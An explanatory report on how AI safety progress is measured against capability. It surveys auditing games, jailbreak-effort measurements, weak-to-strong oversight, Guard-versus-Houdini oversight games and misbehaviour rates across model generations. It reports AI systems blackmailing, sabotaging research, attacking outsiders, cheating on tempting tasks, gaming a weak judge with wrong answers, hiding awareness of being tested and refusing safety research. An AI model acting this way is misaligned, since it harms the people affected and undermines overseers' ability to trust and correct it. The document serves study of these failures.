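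Newer benchmarks use AI agents as investigators, which makes it practical to repeat a search many times. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. The tool uses two copies of the model: one turns the activity, recorded as numbers, into a description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, so the description has to carry information about the original activity. On a benchmark where agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, agents with this tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without access to the misaligned model's training data.

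The tool was also useful on a model with no planted flaw. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Nobody knew the right answer in advance, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

When agents act as investigators, the measurement again depends on their capability. Suppose this year's agent finds the flaw in 30% of attempts without a tool and 50% with the tool, and next year's agent finds it in 60% without the tool and 65% with it. Audits have become more successful, but the tool's contribution has fallen from 20 percentage points to 5. A tool developer who reported only the rise from 50% to 65% would be crediting the tool with an improvement that came from the agent.

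Auditing games have two other weaknesses. If every model has a flaw, investigators aren't penalized for false alarms, so some models should have no flaw. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident, especially if the training data describe it.

A tool may also work less well on newer models than on the model used in the game. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An auditing technique that relies on reading that reasoning could still score well on an old benchmark while missing more in current models.

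### Whether the gains carry over

All of these designs can show a real gain on one test that disappears on others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. Its main tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it can achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then trained copies of it on different data and repeated the tests.

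| Added training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behavior in near-copies of the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More data of that kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Good advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two methods did equally well on these tests, though they used different amounts of data. Training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, so to do well on the main tests, the model already had to apply the lesson to a different kind of situation.

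Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from that training, though, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

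Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A company that does this improves its safety score but loses a warning sign.

The researchers think the advice worked because it taught the model why some actions are better than others. The quality of the explanations also mattered. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out this step, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of 1%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

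The effect of a safety method can also depend on what a model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how the models should behave, then gave them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. A with-and-without comparison therefore measures a method's effect on a particular model, and other models may respond differently.

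By December 2026, the picture at Anthropic was not especially encouraging. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is the judgment of a team that studies the models closely, but it doesn't include a failure rate. It also doesn't contradict the results on teaching reasons. Those experiments used older Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they lack systematic evidence about how the methods scale. Still, it is a reason to measure generalization every time instead of assuming it.

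Variety in the tests seems to help. In Chen and colleagues' study, methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalize, while those developed against several did. The researchers used their unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so it was no longer a fully independent test of the chosen ones. They therefore tested those methods with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to draw out misbehavior. With the chosen methods, models did better than the original models on almost every type of failure and conversation length, and the gains mostly held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

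### Why careful comparisons erode

Ren and colleagues warned that holding the model constant is only a norm, and that popular benchmarks give people a reason to ignore it. A researcher who keeps an old model and improves its safety training might gain 3 points, while a competitor who switches to a bigger model gains 10. If a leaderboard shows only final scores, the competitor ranks higher. Companies have even less reason to keep the model constant, because they sell whole models and change many things between releases.

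In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published a test of how well image models cope with blur, noise and similar problems. One of their metrics removes the advantage of higher accuracy on clean images by subtracting a model's error rate on those images from its error rate on damaged ones. Suppose an old model gets 40% of clean images and 70% of damaged ones wrong, and a new model gets 20% and 50% wrong. The new model is much more accurate on damaged images, but damage adds 30 points to both models' error rates, so this metric shows no progress in robustness.

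Ren and colleagues cite the 2021 paper on OpenAI's image model CLIP as an example of the later drift away from such metrics. The paper only partly fits, because it also reported how far accuracy on unusual images exceeded what ordinary accuracy would predict, which is a version of the remainder method. But plain accuracy is easier to explain and advertise, and it rises with every better model, while subtracting the expected part usually leaves researchers with a smaller number to report.

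### What a good metric needs

A metric of differential safety progress should control for capability in its formula, as calibration error does but the Brier score does not. Where this isn't possible, a paper that reports a gain should also report the same model's scores without the safety method.

The metric should also give low scores to trivial strategies, such as refusing every request or reporting a flaw in every model. Evaluations should report the size of any capability loss, because a pass-or-fail check doesn't distinguish between no loss and a loss almost large enough to fail.

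Some of the tests should differ substantially from the training data, and developers should not use those tests for training or for choosing between methods. Developers who pick the best of 150 attempts should retest it on new questions to reduce the effect of luck on its score. They should also repeat the training several times, since a gain smaller than the usual difference between runs may be due to chance.

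Finally, researchers need to recheck the metric on new models, just as they would recheck a capabilities correlation. The automated-research experiments meet many of these conditions, but they cover failures for which good benchmarks already existed. Measuring progress is much harder for failures that nobody yet knows how to test for.

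## Measuring the effort needed to defeat a safeguard

Testers can measure some safeguards directly by trying to defeat them and recording how long it takes. A *safeguard* is a method of stopping users from getting harmful help from a model, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. The hours of expert work needed to defeat a safeguard are the closest equivalent to METR's time horizon for this one kind of safety.

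### Why time is a useful unit

Most tests of safeguards report the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Once models refuse nearly all of them, the score can barely rise and developers need a harder test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes two such changes. The company's standard tests for disallowed content had become "relatively saturated", so it built new ones from conversations that its models were handling badly. It also replaced its jailbreak benchmark with one in which the attacker adapts over several turns. Scores on the old and new tests aren't comparable, so each change interrupts the record over time. The time needed to defeat a safeguard has no such ceiling, so testers can still measure it when a safeguard lasts a month.

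A refusal rate also doesn't measure how much effort the attacker needed. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) proposes giving attackers a fixed budget and measuring how soon they first succeed. The method comes from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until a patient relapses. Attempts that use up the budget without succeeding still count as evidence that the safeguard lasts at least that long.

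Hours are also easy to compare across models and to convert into money. If an expert charges $200 an hour, a seven-hour attack costs $1,400, which gives some idea of who could afford it.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known measurement of this kind comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2025. The Institute timed its experts as they tried to get two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, to help with biological misuse. The experts had to find a *universal jailbreak*, meaning a technique that works across a range of harmful requests, and it had to make the model comply at a high rate. According to the Institute, its universal jailbreaks extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

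The first system took the experts 10 minutes and the second over 7 hours, a ratio of about 40. But on the first system they found and applied a weakness that was already public, while on the second they had to invent a new attack.

The figure compares two systems and is not a trend line. The Institute doesn't name them or say whether the same company made both. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release, calls the result a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which makes it sound like a general advance. If it were a trend, the effort needed would double about every five weeks, three times as fast as METR's latest figure for time horizons. The Institute's other results don't support such a trend. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the leader of the Institute's red team, said that some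 developers' latest models took about 5 hours to jailbreak and others about 30 minutes. If the Institute had chosen a 30-minute model for its second test, the ratio would have been 3.

Luck matters too. Suppose two systems are equally hard to defeat, and an expert's chance of success is the same in every hour of searching. Then the chance that the second search takes at least *r* times as long as the first is

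P = 1 / (1 + r)

A ratio of 3 or more would come up a quarter of the time, and a ratio of 42 or more about once in 43 pairs. If the Institute timed one search per system, the second was probably harder to defeat, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600 (a 95% interval). Real searches are less random than this because experts learn as they go, but the "40" is still far less precise than it looks. The second system also needed a new attack, which is separate evidence that it was better protected.

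### Uneven protection

The Institute defeated every system it had tested. This was still true in May 2026, when The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the Institute's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had examined.

How long a safeguard lasted depended heavily on the developer and the type of request. The last two rows below use the rounded times Davies gave in his talk.

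| Comparison | Longer time | Shorter time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes | About 40 |
| One model, biological misuse against other harmful requests | About 5 hours | About 10 minutes | About 30 |
| Recent models from different developers, biological misuse | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes | About 10 |

For a single model, the gap in effort between two kinds of request was nearly as large as the widely reported improvement. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended categories, so the 7-hour result describes safeguards at their best. Some companies run extra monitoring models just for that category. Requests in it also have fewer legitimate uses than those in some other categories, so a company can block more of them without annoying many customers. At the other extreme, the UK AI Security Institute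 found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. The institute's shorter summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that the expert time needed to defeat safeguards is increasing for "certain models and categories".

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much harder to protect. Users can easily undo the model's training to refuse and switch off any filters around it. The developer can't fix a weakness later because it no longer controls the copies. The Institute's attacks on such models were very fast, taking about as long as attacks on poorly defended closed models. Some early research suggests that developers could keep dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it, but it is unclear how well this works in practice.

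The Institute attributes strong protection mainly to the resources companies put into defense, rather than to model capability. The time experts need to defeat a safeguard is therefore a promising measure of differential safety progress, because a developer can't increase it much just by training a smarter model.

A developer can raise the effort needed to defeat a safeguard by blocking more harmless requests. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around its cybersecurity filters, which block some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

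### The adaptation buffer

Seven hours is not long for a determined group, and the Institute does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with a given capability has fallen quickly, so sooner or later someone will release one with little protection.

Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still delay misuse. The Institute uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when defenders know about or expect a dangerous capability and when malicious people can use it. During this time, people can use the capability for good, governments can strengthen their rules, and society can prepare.

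The length of the buffer depends largely on how fast open-weight models catch up. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that they generally lagged closed models by four to eight months. In a 2026 study of hacking ability, the Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag in hacking ability had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A safeguard that takes 70 hours to defeat instead of 7 gives better protection during the buffer, but it doesn't delay the release of comparable open models.

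A poorly protected closed model can end the buffer even sooner. Suppose three models are equally capable, and experts need 7 hours to defeat the safeguards on the first, 5 hours on the second, and 30 minutes on the third. An attacker who can choose any of them needs only 30 minutes, even if the first model's safeguards are improved to take twice as long to defeat.

Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity uses a similar idea. It compares what a jailbroken model can do with what other tools available at the time can do. In one of its examples, a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

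### Results from 2026

The Institute doesn't seem to have published another timed pair by late November 2026. The closest result appeared in The New York Times, which reported in May that the red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Six hours is a long time for a category other than biological misuse, so protection may have spread to cybersecurity. But the newspaper doesn't explain how the team defined success, and a single attack on one model can't extend the series.

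A larger comparison measures effort in dollars instead of hours. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July for the nonprofit FAR.AI. They combined publicly known techniques into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, including chemical, biological and cyber threats.

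| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the costs show how hard an attack is to find, rather than what anyone would pay for it. The two figures over $14,000 are estimated lower bounds because no attack succeeded in those cases.

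The same project provides limited evidence of change over time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous versions of the two strongest models, had also resisted every attack. The number of expert-designed attacks that worked in biology fell from 10 for Grok 4.3 to none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas the newer Grok model was about as vulnerable as the older one or more so.

GPT-5.5 shows why a clean result needs careful interpretation. OpenAI released it in April, so it was probably the chatbot whose safeguards the Institute defeated in six hours in the spring. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out the attacks a patient expert would use, which adapt to the model's responses. OpenAI may also have fixed the weakness before July.

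Developers' own figures are harder to relate to effort. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell by a factor of almost five, but this doesn't mean that an expert would need five times as long to defeat the safeguards. Sol had resisted every attack in FAR.AI's comparison despite its low refusal rate in OpenAI's tests, probably because separate filters around the model caught much of what it failed to refuse.

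### What expert time leaves out

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". One problem is that the hours depend on the attacker. His team has responded to every advance in defense with more sophisticated attacks. If its experts become twice as fast and a new model still takes them seven hours, its defenses are about twice as good as those of a model that took seven hours last year, but the measurement shows no progress. Testers could correct for this by attacking an old system again with current methods, if it is still available in its original form.

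FAR.AI's results show how much an attacker's skill can matter. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of random attacks and 77% of expert-designed ones were universal jailbreaks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. Both sets of attacks drew on the same techniques, so choosing techniques well multiplied the success rate by about 12 for Grok and 26 for Gemini.

Computers can also take over much of the expert's work. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a tool could sharply reduce the expert hours needed even if the safeguard were no weaker. Defenders use automation as well. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips to search for universal jailbreaks. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues for comparing attacks at equal computing effort. A useful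 test would report both the human hours and the computing used, because neither is enough alone.

Another problem is that only the first attacker has to put in the full effort. If someone spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and shares it with 99 others, the average is about four minutes of discovery time per person. Anthropic's draft scale therefore scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique separately from how much work it takes to use it. A technique that is already public gets the maximum score for discoverability. How long a weakness remains useful depends on how quickly the company finds and fixes it, which the time to a first success doesn't measure.

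Testers also disagree about what counts as a success. In the tests described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic counted a response as a success if it earned at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer, and the attackers reported their own development time. FAR.AI instead required success on three-quarters of the requests in an area. An attack could meet one standard and fail the other, so hours or dollars from different testers aren't directly comparable. Without an agreed standard, people can also dispute whether a safeguard was defeated at all. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

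The Institute's tests differ from real attacks. Its experts sometimes work on versions whose safeguards differ from those in the public version. Some companies detect and ban malicious users, so a real attacker could lose an account partway through. The Institute stops timing when the model complies, but an attacker may still be unable to use the answer. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, but it does not estimate how much longer.

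## Measuring oversight of models stronger than their overseers

*Oversight* means checking and correcting what an AI system does, whereas safeguards are aimed at the system's users. Either people or other AI systems can oversee a model, but oversight gets harder as models take on work that their overseers can't follow. A programmer can read 500 lines of code and judge whether they do what she asked, but she can't do that with a million lines.

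Researchers can measure oversight by recording how often an overseer succeeds as the models it oversees become more capable relative to it. Plotting the success rate against this capability gap gives a curve. People's abilities change slowly, so each new generation of models moves human overseers along the curve toward larger gaps, where success is usually rarer. Better oversight methods raise the whole curve, and oversight keeps pace if the curve rises fast enough to offset the widening gap. This method measures pace directly, without requiring a common unit for safety and capability.

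Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most experiments put a weak AI model in the overseer's place.

### Weak teachers and strong students

The best-known early experiments are from OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. The larger model could copy the mistakes, or it could outperform the small model if it already understood the task from its earlier training and needed the labels only to learn what was wanted.

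For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, and treated the result as its ceiling. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak teacher scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 60%. A student that does no better than its teacher gets 0%.

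A student model can fall further short of its ceiling even when the performance gap recovered (PGR) stays constant. Suppose the teacher scores 60 and PGR is 60%. A student with a ceiling of 80 scores 72, which is 8 points short. A new student with a ceiling of 95 scores 81, which is 14 points short.

Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4. Training the largest took about ten million times as much compute as training the smallest. The results depended on the task.

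| Task | Typical PGR | As the student got larger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest teachers, above 40% across small gaps | PGR fell |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | PGR rose slightly or stayed about the same |

The last row matters most for current practice because companies use such predictions to train their chatbots. In chess, oversight gets worse as the gap between overseer and model widens, which is the pattern people worry about.

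Some simple changes helped, but none worked everywhere. On the language tasks, the researchers rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. When the gap between teacher and student was widest, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Using models of intermediate size, each teaching the next, helped in chess, but only a little on language tasks and not at all with people's preferences.

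Burns and colleagues also name two ways their setup may be too easy. The large models were trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, whereas a superhuman model won't have been trained on examples of superhuman work. Future models may also be very good at predicting what people would say, which would make it easier for them to copy human errors.

### How to read a recovered gap

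Later work has raised doubts about both ends of the PGR scale. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) argues that the usual ceiling is too low because the teacher knows some things that the student would not learn from correct answers alone. In the paper's experiments, teachers scored 79.2% on average, their students 82.5%, and students trained on correct answers 86.3%. A student that combined the knowledge of a student trained on correct answers with the teacher's would score 89.2%. These averages give a PGR of 46% with the usual ceiling and 33% with the higher one.

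The floor can vary as well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve math problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, or at 74.7% when a second copy of it criticized each solution before the weaker model judged it. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues report that the critic recovered 45% of the gap, but they use the result without a critic as the floor. The original formula uses the weaker model's own accuracy, which was 66.7% on these problems. With that floor, the PGR is 76% with the critic and 56% without. PGRs from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same kind of floor and ceiling.

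The highest published scores also call for caution. In an Anthropic project from April 2026, two researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23% on a test of chat preferences. Nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 97% (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of that score may come from fitting the test. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in math and 47% in coding, neither of which they had used to develop it. Another of their top methods gained half a point on Claude Sonnet 4, too little to distinguish from noise.

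The 97% figure also comes from a single pair of models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Without results for wider gaps between models, it shows little about whether oversight research is keeping pace with capabilities.

A high PGR may not require a good overseer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train models without outside labels. The method matched or exceeded training with human supervision on a range of tasks. In such cases, the model already had the knowledge and needed little help to use it. This does not show how well a weak overseer would do with a model that was working against it.

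### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study that harder case. They treat oversight as a game between a weaker model, the *Guard*, and a stronger one, the *Houdini*, which has instructions to defeat it. They measure skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If *G* is the Guard's rating and *H* the Houdini's, then

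chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. If the Guard is 400 points behind, it wins about 9% of the time (1 in 11). If it is 800 points behind, it wins about 1% of the time (1 in 101).

Each model has a *general* rating, taken from public votes on Chatbot Arena, and separate ratings for its skill as Guard and as Houdini in each game. A model's chance of winning depends on how much general capability helps in each role, so a 400-point deficit in general rating doesn't necessarily mean a 9% chance.

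Engels and colleagues expect this relationship to have three parts. Below some level of general capability, a model plays the game badly and small gains in capability don't help. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line, whose slope is the number of points of skill gained per point of general capability. Eventually skill levels off, as in tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player can't get any better. In a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, the models roughly followed this pattern.

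The researchers then had up to 14 models play each other in four games that resemble oversight more closely.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Both roles improved, Guards faster |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the correct answer | Guards improved, debaters hardly did |
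| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden flaw | Both roles improved, Houdinis faster |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly did |

If these slopes held, a general rise in capability would help overseers more than their opponents in three of the four games. Backdoor Code is the worrying exception, though the more capable Houdinis did better there because more of their programs worked, not because they were better at deceiving the Guard.

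### Chains of overseers

People might be able to oversee the strongest model indirectly, by checking a model slightly more capable than themselves, using it to check a slightly stronger one, and continuing up the chain. Each step is easier than overseeing the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances of success at each step.

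Suppose that both roles gain one point of skill for each point of general capability. Let *D* be the total difference in general capability, *n* the number of steps, and *A* the Guard's advantage, meaning how many points ahead it would be against an equally capable Houdini. The Guard at each step is then *D/n* − *A* points behind, and

chance that the whole chain succeeds = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n

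In both examples below, a Guard that tried to do everything in one step would be 400 points behind.

| Steps | No advantage, *D* = 400: each step | Whole chain | Advantage of 600, *D* = 1,000: each step | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 5.8% | 64.0% | 41.0% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 1.7% | 88.2% | 60.6% |
| 8 | 42.9% | 0.1% | 93.9% | 60.5% |

Without an advantage, the Guard is more likely to lose than win at every step, and a longer chain only gives it more chances to lose. If the Guard has a large advantage, a chain can make oversight likely to succeed when it would otherwise probably fail. The success rate peaks at 62% with six steps, and adding more lowers it. So the case for chains depends on whether catching bad behavior is easier than getting away with it when both sides are equally capable.

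Engels and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their four games, using the slopes they had measured and the best number of steps for each. With a general gap of 400 points, they estimate that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates generally fall as the gap grows.

The Guard's 51.7% success rate in Debate is much higher than its rate in the other games, but a judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time, so the Guard is contributing almost nothing. The 9.4% rate in Wargames probably has more to do with rules that favor the Houdini than with the gap between Guard and Houdini, since more capable Houdinis hardly did better in that game. For judging whether safety research is keeping pace with capabilities, it is more important to know how quickly the success rate falls as the gap widens than how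 high it is at one gap size.

Even a good chain might not be enough if developers need a new one for each generation of models. If each chain has a 90% chance of success, there is a 52% chance of at least one failure within seven generations.

### Beyond the data

The general ratings of the models in the study ranged from 1103, for a small Llama model, to 1377, for an early-2025 version of GPT-4o, so no two were 400 points apart. The estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the data and assume that skill does not level off. In the Backdoor Code games that the models played, even the strongest Houdinis won only about half the time against the weakest Guards. The much more pessimistic 10.0% estimate comes from the extended lines. It is too low if the Houdinis' skill levels off first and too high if the Guards' does. Current models are far beyond the range in which anyone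 has measured these slopes.

The calculation also leaves out how similar the two models are. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for their higher accuracy. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. Neighboring models in a chain may well come from the same company and share much of their training, so the overseer could miss the mistakes it is supposed to catch.

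Researchers also need to know the right answer to score an overseer, but oversight matters most in work where nobody knows it, such as open-ended research or weighing competing values. Games also end quickly and have clear winners. In Wargames, another AI model improvised the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the results may depend as much on that model as on the players.

Weak models may also be poor substitutes for people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked human and AI judges about little-known scientific and technical developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.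 Part of the contrast is because these two models had much less room to improve than people did. Still, a curve based on AI judges could overstate or understate how well human judges would do.

A wider gap in ability between a model and its overseer can help, because a stronger model is also a better critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on coding and logic problems. In three pairs, the critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts and was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. One of those three had the widest gap of the five pairs, with the stronger model solving 62.5% of the problems and the judge 12.5%. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the overall gap matters less than whether the overseer can use the stronger model's help.

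Success rates can also change during training. The models in Engels and colleagues' games weren't trained against their overseers, but in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the student trained against one judge for a long time. Without a critic, the student learned to give wrong answers that the judge approved, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge's performance held up much longer. When the researchers weakened the judge, it deteriorated faster, but an extra round of debate nearly restored the student's accuracy. This is an example of raising the curve, though only in math and only with a limit on the length of the critic's arguments. Without that limit, the critic learned to win over the judge through length alone.

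### Models watching models

These low success rates seem to contradict Barak's view, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, that models can already monitor other models as long as they don't scheme or collude. He thinks this ability is partly why alignment has kept improving even though AI has arguably outgrown reliable human supervision.

The two views are compatible because they concern different situations. Engels and colleagues told the stronger model to defeat its overseer, so their results apply if Barak's condition fails. As long as it holds, an overseer has the much easier job of catching mostly errors that nobody is trying to hide. But the condition could fail without anyone noticing. Barak warns that if models began to scheme, even measuring how aligned they were would be hard, because they can already often tell what situation they are in. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*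 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report for the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the Institute had anticipated.

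## Misbehaviour rates across model generations

A model's *misbehavior rate* is the share of tests or tasks in which it does something its developer counts as misaligned, such as lying about its work or sabotaging a project. Companies publish these rates in system cards, the documents they release with new models. A falling rate from one model to the next is weaker evidence of improving safety than it looks, because people give newer models more to do and newer models are better at noticing tests.

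### Where the rates come from

Waiting for released models to misbehave would be slow and dangerous, so testers put models in simulated situations that might lead them to misbehave. An AI auditor, often running in Petri, makes up what the model sees, such as a user's messages or a program's output. Another AI model then reads the transcripts and marks any that contain misbehaviour.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used this method at the UK AI Security Institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They generated 100 scenarios to test whether a model would attack people who had nothing to do with its assigned hacking exercise. Each scenario gives the model an exercise, a permitted target and a summary of its own failed attempts so far. An attack on an outsider has five stages, from researching them to trying to send them malicious code. All eight models often reached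 the first stage, but four of them reached the last in no more than 1% of runs. The misbehaviour rate calculated from the same transcripts can therefore be high or very low, depending on which stage counts as misbehaviour.

Testers choose situations that encourage misbehaviour, so a rate of 8% doesn't mean that a model misbehaves in 8% of ordinary tasks. The rates are useful mainly for comparing models on the same test.

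### A series with changing tests

Published results for Claude models from 2025 and 2026 come from different tests. The AI Security Institute ran two rounds of tests for sabotage of AI research. *Overview*, an independent summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for destructive actions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often models cheated in a task built to tempt them. Figures for attacks on outsiders come from 100 scenarios by Järviniemi and colleagues.

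| Test | Claude models, oldest first | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging research | Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 (preview) | No cases found |
| Continuing sabotage already under way | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 | 3%, 4%, 7%, 0% |
| Destructive actions | A model two generations older, Mythos Preview | 25%, 0.8% |
| Trying to send malicious code to an outsider | Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 | 8%, 60%, 1%, 0.3%, 0% |
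| Cheating in a tempting task | Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 | 57%, 34% |

Only numbers in the same row are comparable. For example, the sabotage rate is zero in the first row and several percent in the second, but the second row uses a newer test that starts with the sabotage already in progress, which makes it easier for a model to fail. The AI Security Institute also warned that its earlier test might miss models that sabotage work only when they are confident of success.

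Different tests can also give opposite impressions of one model. Mythos Preview had a very low rate of destructive actions, and Anthropic considered it the company's best-aligned model at the time, yet it continued sabotage more often than the other three models in its row. In the same round of tests, it almost never refused to help with safety research, though earlier models had often refused. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures and had a profile similar to Mythos Preview's. These results would not have led a reader to expect the 60% rate for Mythos 5.

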